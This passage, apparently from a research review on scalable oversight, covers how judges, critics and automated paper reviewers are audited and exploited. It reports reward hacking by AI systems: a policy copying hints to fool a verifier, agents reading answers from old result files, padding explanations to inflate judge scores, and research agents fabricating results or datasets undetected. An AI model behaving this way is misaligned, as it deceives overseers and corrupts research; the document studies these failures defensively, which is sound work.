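Large failures can therefore be found by checking a few outputs. In Su's case, about 85% of accepted answers lacked the reference, which would have been obvious from a couple of dozen. Detecting a slow decline takes many more outputs, and if an expert needs half an hour for each, reviewing 200 at each of 20 checkpoints takes 2,000 hours.

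A thorough first audit reduces the number of outputs needed in later ones. If the starting rate of 10% is known almost exactly, about 85 outputs per later checkpoint are enough. Testing many checkpoints increases the number needed, because with 20 tests at a 5% risk each, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as much as 64%. Keeping that overall risk near 5% takes about 370 outputs per checkpoint instead of 200.

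By checking accepted outputs, experts can estimate the share of them that are wrong, but not the judge's false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Measuring a rise in that rate to the same precision takes 200 wrong outputs. If the policy is right 80% of the time, experts would have to check about 1,000 outputs to find that many.

These figures assume the experts are right. If they overlook half of the errors, a rise from 10% to 20% looks like a rise from 5% to 10%, and detecting it takes about 430 outputs. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that the share overlooked can also grow, since their evaluators missed more errors after the policy had trained. If that share grows enough to offset the increase in errors, an audit of any size will show no change. Experts need enough time, and preferably tools, to work out the answer for themselves.

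### Using the labels in training

A developer who is paying for labels can also train on them. Moya and colleagues propose a correction that pushes the policy away from errors the auditors have found. Let p be the acceptance rate and h the probability that the policy writes one of those errors. Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction ∇p, which raises acceptance fastest. The corrected direction is

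∇p − λ P ∇h

where λ sets the strength of the correction and P removes the part of ∇h that lies along ∇p. Without P, pushing against the errors could also slow the growth in acceptance. With it, acceptance grows at the same rate for the moment, and because the verifier accepts every right answer, whatever the correction takes away from accepted errors goes to right answers. The formal guarantee requires audits that cover every error the policy makes, though a sample can be enough if it points in roughly the same direction.

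The test used a small Qwen2 model that had to replace digits in a sequence according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always earned the reward. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were right. With the correction, 97.2% were right when auditors checked every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they checked a quarter of them.

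That striking recovery supports the theory's main claim that even partial outside information can change the outcome. But auditing a quarter of the accepted answers takes a lot of labels. A run with 300 rounds of 256 answers, half of them accepted, would need about 9,600. The test may also overstate how well sparse auditing works, because copying the hint gave the policy one easy way to cheat, so each audited case was informative about all the rest. With many kinds of error, random audits could miss the rare ones. Auditing the judge before training, for example with the exposure measure from Lyu and colleagues, could help decide where to audit during training.

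### Planted flaws

Expert review is expensive because nobody knows in advance which outputs are wrong. A developer can instead plant errors and check whether the critic catches them.

Wahi accidentally discovered one way to detect exploitation. Agents that reviewed contracts scored a perfect 47 out of 47, even though one case had a faulty reference answer that required them to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. No honest reviewer would do that, so the perfect score meant that the agents had found the answers, which they had been reading from old result files. Without access to those files, the same system scored 68.1%. Wahi now plants an impossible case in test sets.

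An impossible case catches an agent that has seen the answers but not one that has learned what the judge scores highly. In the same project, an optimizer learned to fill its explanations with terms that raised the judge's scores. The score for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no better at finding defects.

Realistic work with known errors is more useful for testing critics. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled five such datasets in *FindTheFlaws*, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Experts checked the solutions and marked or described the errors, so the datasets can be used to test both whether a critic can tell that a solution is flawed and whether it can say what the flaw is.

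A model can recognize that a solution is flawed without being able to identify the error. On science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from correct ones but worse at identifying the error. The hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the fault in 40% of them. Human experts agreed with the reference description of the fault only 26% of the time, so part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as the fault. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

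A critic can correctly reject a flawed proof just because it looks untidy, and a policy can then get past it by tidying the proof without fixing the error. This is harder when the critic has found the actual error. Scoring a critic both on whether its verdicts are right and on whether it finds the error can therefore reveal when its good verdicts rest on appearance.

If the judge is frozen, its score on a fixed collection of flaws will stay the same throughout training, apart from noise, however badly the policy is exploiting it. To detect a change, the developer has to plant flaws in the current policy's own work, for example by altering one number in a solution known to be correct. If the judge caught 80% of such changes at the start and catches 40% later, the policy's style has made errors harder for the judge to detect.

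Even then, the planted flaws may not resemble the ones the policy has learned to produce. Recchia and colleagues warn that the errors in their datasets may differ from those of deceptive models or models trained in debate. Suppose a critic catches 80% of planted flaws and finds eight natural ones. If it catches natural flaws at the same rate, there are about ten in all. But if it catches only 20% of them, there are about 40, and the estimate based on planted flaws is about 30 too low.

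The error probably goes in this direction, because training rewards the flaws that the critic misses. Flaws from a model trained to fool a critic, like Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover, should be more realistic. But training such a model requires an answer key, so a developer would have to produce the flaws on tasks that have one and hope that the critic has the same weaknesses on tasks that don't.

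## Automated paper reviewers as selection signals for AI-written research

Research papers combine most of the difficulties described so far. They have no answer key, an expert needs hours to assess one, and language models can write them much faster than people can read them. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026) mentions one system that wrote papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 in 228 hours. Developers of such systems have turned to critic models that review papers the way conferences do. These automated reviewers can rank drafts, reject weak ones or supply a training reward, and in each role their errors affect which papers survive.

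### A reviewer that scores finished papers

The best-known system is the AI Scientist, which Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. It proposes ideas in machine learning, runs the experiments and writes the paper. The original version starts from human-written code, while its successor writes its own code and explores a tree of experiments. Language models choose which branches to develop. An "Automated Reviewer" then scores the finished paper and recommends accepting or rejecting it.

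Lu and colleagues gave a general-purpose model the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but did not train it on past decisions. The model writes five reviews and then makes a decision in the role of a senior reviewer. The researchers compared its decisions with real ones from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading conference. The human figures come from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment that measured how well reviewers agree.

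| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated, papers from 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated, papers from 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers and the share of rejected papers that a reviewer classifies correctly. The 2025 papers appeared after the model's training cutoff, so it could not have memorized which ones were accepted.

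Human reviewers and the Automated Reviewer have about the same overall accuracy, but people mostly err by rejecting good papers, while the Automated Reviewer mostly errs by accepting bad ones. Accepting bad papers is the worse error for a system that produces many weak drafts. If one draft in ten deserves acceptance and the 2025 error rates apply, only 15% of the drafts the Automated Reviewer accepts are good, compared with 24% of those human reviewers accept. A stricter cutoff would narrow this difference but would also reject more good drafts.

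People have also rated papers by the AI Scientist, but those ratings provide little evidence about the automated reviewer. Lu and colleagues chose three papers by hand, after checking the topic, code and formatting, and submitted them to an ICLR workshop with the organizers' consent. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance at a workshop that took 70% of submissions, and the other two scored too low. The team judged that none of the three met the standard of the main conference.

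The reviewer has had more influence as a measure of progress. It gives higher scores to papers written with newer models and to papers based on more experiments. Sakana AI, the company that led the project, calls the first trend a scaling law and expects future versions to be much more capable. The papers' science may well be improving, since newer models write better code. But newer models also write more convincingly, and a reviewer that overrates convincing writing would show the same trend even if the science had not improved.

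### The best of 20 drafts

Even a reviewer with no systematic bias overstates the quality of whatever it selects. Suppose the quality of drafts follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the reviewer's score is quality plus an independent error of the same size. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 20 values from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so

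score of the best draft = 1.87 × 1.41 ≈ 2.6

quality of the best draft = 2.6 / 2 ≈ 1.3

Both figures are in standard deviations of quality above the average draft. Half of the apparent gain is luck, an instance of the regressional Goodhart effect.

For other reviewers, the quality of the chosen draft is 1.87 × r, where r is the correlation between score and quality. Such a reviewer prefers the better of two random drafts with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

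| Correlation with quality | Prefers the better of two drafts | Quality of the best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100% | 1.9 |
| 0.71 (equal error) | 75% | 1.3 |
| 0.31 | 60% | 0.6 |
| 0.15 | 55% | 0.3 |

Averaging several reviews helps if their errors are independent. Five independent equal-error reviewers would raise the quality of the chosen draft from 1.3 to 1.7. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, five reviewers would raise it to only about 1.5, and adding more would make almost no difference. Five reviews from a single model probably share even more of their errors.

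### A reviewer as the training reward

*CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained a paper-writing model on a reviewer's scores. The reviewer, CycleReviewer, is a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned on the reviews of 4,189 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024. It simulates several reviewers, from the harshest to the most generous, and averages their scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

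CycleReviewer matched the conference's decision on 74.2% of held-out papers, compared with 75.4% for individual human reviewers and between 45% and 53% for general-purpose models of the time. Its scores typically differed from the average of a paper's human scores by 0.92 points, compared with 1.16 points for a single reviewer's score. That second comparison somewhat favours the model, because its score is an average of several simulated scores, which varies less than one person's score.

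Weng and colleagues first trained the policy, CycleResearcher, on about 12,700 accepted papers. It then wrote three papers for each reading list, and CycleReviewer scored them. The best and worst papers became a pair for preference training, which used a method related to DPO that needs no reference model. Weng and colleagues then repeated the process with the updated policy.

To save time, the researchers had the policy make up its experimental results. The reward therefore could not depend on whether a proposed method worked, because nobody had tested it. A policy trained this way can earn a higher score by inventing better results, which the reviewer has no way to check.

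Training raised the average score of the 12-billion-parameter policy from 5.12 to 5.36. Selection had a much larger effect, with the average reaching 7.02 when Weng and colleagues kept the best of 100 papers. They then asked three experienced language processing researchers to rate the selected papers, along with papers by an early version of the AI Scientist.

| Papers | CycleReviewer's score | Human score |
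|---|---|---|
| Accepted at conferences | 5.69 | 6.4 |
| AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 |
| CycleResearcher, no selection | 5.36 | Not rated |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |

CycleReviewer scored the papers it had selected well above accepted ICLR papers, but human reviewers scored them well below. The accepted papers were scored by ICLR's own reviewers, so the three experts who rated the selected papers may have been stricter. But strictness can't explain why CycleReviewer's scores were 2.2 points higher than the experts' for the papers it had selected and only 0.7 points higher for the AI Scientist's papers, since the same experts rated the papers from both AI systems.

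This is the closest thing to a measurement of overoptimization in automated paper review, but it is rough. The AI Scientist papers that CycleReviewer scored may not be the ones the experts read. The experts also didn't rate any unselected CycleResearcher papers, so selection may have helped, though by much less than the scores suggest. If half of the 1.66-point gain from selection was real, as in the equal-error example, the experts would have given unselected papers about 4.0.

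### What automated reviewers overrate

Weng and colleagues' experiment shows that the reviewer overrated the papers it chose, but it doesn't identify which features of the papers caused the inflated scores. Other researchers have looked for such features by testing reviewers on papers that were neither selected using the reviewers' scores nor written by models trained against them.

The simplest error automated reviewers make is scoring papers too high. Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, gave the full text of papers to nine open-weight models, whose average scores ranged from 7.6 to 9.0 out of 10, while human scores were mostly between 3 and 7. The models were off by 4.5 to 6.2 points on the papers people had rated lowest and by only about 0.5 to 1 point on those rated highest. A reviewer that gave every paper an 8 would show much the same pattern, so the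 smaller error on highly rated papers is weak evidence that the models can recognize good work.

If an AI reviewer is uniformly too generous, a fixed acceptance cutoff stops working, but a ranking is unaffected because adding three points to every score doesn't change the order. A ranking's usefulness depends on how well the scores correlate with quality. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had AI reviewers score 60 ICLR papers. The AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with human scores and 0.49 with each other.

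Noise in human scores lowers their correlation with AI scores. If human scores had a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality, and human and AI reviewers made unrelated errors, AI scores would have a correlation of 0.3 with quality. Quality would then account for only 0.09 of the 0.49 correlation between AI reviewers, so most of their agreement would come from shared errors.

The gap was smaller in real reviews for ICLR 2026, 21% of which detection software had labelled as AI-generated. On about 8,000 papers with both kinds of review, the average human score distinguished accepted from rejected papers with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.71 for the average AI score. Most papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones, which makes the human average more reliable.

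In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested specific influences one at a time. They had two models score 100 ICLR 2025 submissions, a quarter of them rejected, from 0 to 10 before and after a single change.

| Change | Gemini 2.5 | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper attributed to a leading laboratory | +0.21 | +0.29 |
| Paper attributed to a little-known institution | −0.85 | −0.59 |
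| Claims reworded cautiously | −0.52 | −0.26 |
| Claims reworded boldly | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| Confident rebuttal with no new evidence | +0.42 | +0.65 |

Neutral rewording had no detectable effect, so the penalty for caution didn't come from the rewriting itself. Bold wording also lowered scores slightly, so these models do not simply reward confidence. A policy trained against them would have a reason to drop its caveats but not to use bolder wording. The rebuttals raised scores for at least 81% of papers and lowered none. Slanted summaries of related work, the last influence tested, had smaller effects that differed between the models.

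In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers about experiments that never took place. The papers used different presentation strategies, such as claiming unusually large gains. Three OpenAI models reviewed them, and the researchers set the acceptance cutoff using 200 real ICLR submissions.

At a cutoff meant to match ICLR's acceptance rate of 32%, the reviewers accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on the style. The study's headline acceptance rate of 82% comes from a more lenient cutoff. Papers that claimed large gains were accepted most often. Depending on the style, at least one reviewer raised an integrity concern in 31% to 52% of papers, but the concern often didn't affect the score. o3, which raised most of these concerns, gave accepting scores to between 26% and 52% of the papers it had flagged.

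Asking for an explicit integrity check did not solve this. On a mix of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, the share flagged with a concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%. These figures pool the real and fabricated papers. With the check, o3 flagged 82% of fabricated papers and 45% of real ones, while the other two reviewers did no better than guessing.

Jiang and colleagues also prove that averaging scores from more reviewers makes the combined score more stable. The proof assumes that reviewers err independently, so it doesn't cover errors they share, such as overrating large claimed gains. The study had no human reviewers for comparison, and a person who saw only the paper might also miss invented data.

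### Papers optimized against a reviewer

The static tests by Wang and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues show that reviewers make errors a policy could exploit. The claim that a policy would exploit them is an inference.

The inference is fairly plausible for some errors by Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure, because language models already write polished, confident papers without being prompted to. It is less certain for wholesale fabrication, because GPT-5 was instructed to invent its data. That doesn't show how often a research system would do so unprompted, although CycleResearcher was trained on a task that included inventing data.

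Baumann and colleagues tested very light optimization. A language model received each of the 60 papers and an AI review of it, then rewrote the text once without running new experiments. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewer. Only GPT models did the rewriting, but scores from a Claude reviewer also rose more often than they fell. The rewritten papers were more similar to each other than the originals were.

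Baumann and colleagues describe the changes as mostly stylistic, and the more substantial ones as mostly interpretations that the results didn't support. They base this on an analysis of the wording, which found more words of emphasis and more hedges in the rewritten papers. The hedges probably didn't cause the gain, since Wang and colleagues found a penalty for caution. Some of the gain could be deserved, because a clearer paper is a better one. New human scores for the rewritten papers would show how much.

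Other systems put a draft through many rounds of review and revision. Kong and colleagues cite one called ARIS, which raised a draft's score from 5.0 to 7.5 overnight. It also ran more than 20 experiments and removed claims that its evidence didn't support, so part of that improvement was probably real, but we can't tell from the score how much.

Experiments have shown that automated reviewers' scores rise under training, selection and revision. Only Weng and colleagues also collected human ratings of the optimized papers, and they had no human ratings from before the selection. In the missing experiment, which need not be especially large, experts would rate randomly chosen papers and the automated reviewer's top choices without knowing which were which. If expert ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 150 papers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a half-point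 difference. At three hours per paper, the ratings would take 900 hours of expert time.

### What a finished paper leaves out

Better judgment won't help a reviewer if the paper lacks the necessary information. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) audited two research systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist. They invented a task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that it could not have appeared in either system's training data.

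Neither system used test data for training, and Luo and colleagues found no sign that either deliberately reported only flattering metrics. But both sometimes made up their own datasets or used only part of the ones provided, without mentioning this in the papers they wrote. Both also used an internal scoring step with access to the test results to choose which experiments to report. That step favoured versions with strong test results even when their training or validation results were weak.

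The best-of-20 problem can also occur inside a single paper. Suppose a system tries 20 versions of a method, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each one on its own 1,000 examples. The measured accuracies will have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points from chance alone, so the best of them will average about 72.7%. The paper then reports a gain of 2.7 points that doesn't exist. If it leaves out the other 19 versions, readers can't find the mistake.

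Luo and colleagues had a language model look for such problems. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it could also read the system's logs and code. This suggests that anyone who selects AI-written research automatically could easily improve the selection by giving the reviewer the whole record of the work.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems and found that 83% had released their code but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. None of the systems built on language models had an externally validated check on its results inside its research loop.

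### Judging alignment research

AI safety research is a demanding case for automated reviewers, because developers would like to automate it and many of its questions have no agreed measure of success. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models choose the better of two research proposals in this field. On 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

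With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. If 60% is the model's true accuracy and the experts' labels are correct, its judgments have a correlation of 0.31 with quality. If the pairs were also typical of what a research system produces, using this model to pick the best of 20 proposals would raise quality by 0.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.4 for a judge that was right 77% of the time.

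Newer models did no better in Sarah Wang's November 2026 rerun, where two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The same margin of error applies, so a score somewhat below half may be bad luck. Still, the results show no sign that research judgment improves automatically as models become more capable.

Automated researchers do much better when they can measure the result. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) describes AI agents at Anthropic that reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents could test whether an idea made a failure rarer, so choosing unpromising ideas would only waste some experiments. However, their success is meaningful only to the extent that the measurements are accurate.

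*IdeaTaste* (2026) suggests why good research proposals are hard to pick out by reading them. It compares proposals from six models with papers that people in the same fields later published. In blinded expert review, the AI proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Proposals whose ideas matched no human paper did worst. Presentation is therefore a poor guide to which of these proposals will work, and a reviewer that gives it much weight will select for what the models already do well.

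### The case for automated review

Defenders of automated review can point out that human review is slow, expensive and unreliable. Conferences can't find enough qualified reviewers as submissions grow. According to Baumann and colleagues, who answer several such defences, the NeurIPS experiments showed that roughly half of accepted papers would have had a different outcome with different reviewers. By that standard, the Automated Reviewer's balanced accuracy of 66% is as good as can be expected.

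People also find AI reviews useful. The AAAI conference provided them alongside human reviews in 2026, and participants in a large survey preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. A reviewer can list faults usefully without scoring papers accurately, so it can help an author even if its scores would make a poor reward.

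Another defence is that human scores are the wrong standard. Akella and colleagues found that AI scores correlate more strongly with later measures such as citations than with human scores. This doesn't show that AI reviewers predict citations better than human reviewers do. Papers old enough to have a long citation record may also have been in the models' training data, along with other papers that praised them.

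The strongest argument for automated reviewers is their consistency. A consistent reviewer treats similar papers alike, which is fairer to authors who don't tailor their papers to it. But consistency becomes a weakness when papers are optimized against the reviewer. Baumann and colleagues argue that human errors are spread over many people with different backgrounds, so a trick that works on one reviewer often fails on the next, while a trick that works on a widely used model works wherever that model is used.

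This fits Plesner and colleagues' finding that random errors do little harm in training. A human reviewer and an automated one with the same accuracy can therefore be equally good for judging a paper once but have very different effects when used as a reward.

A cheap automated reviewer also lets a developer score 100 drafts instead of two, and each additional draft is another chance for a scoring error to determine which one is selected. The developer can keep much of the saving by using the reviewer to discard the lowest-scoring drafts and having experts choose among the rest. In the equal-error example, an expert who judged quality perfectly but read only the reviewer's top five of 20 drafts would usually find one better than the reviewer's first choice.
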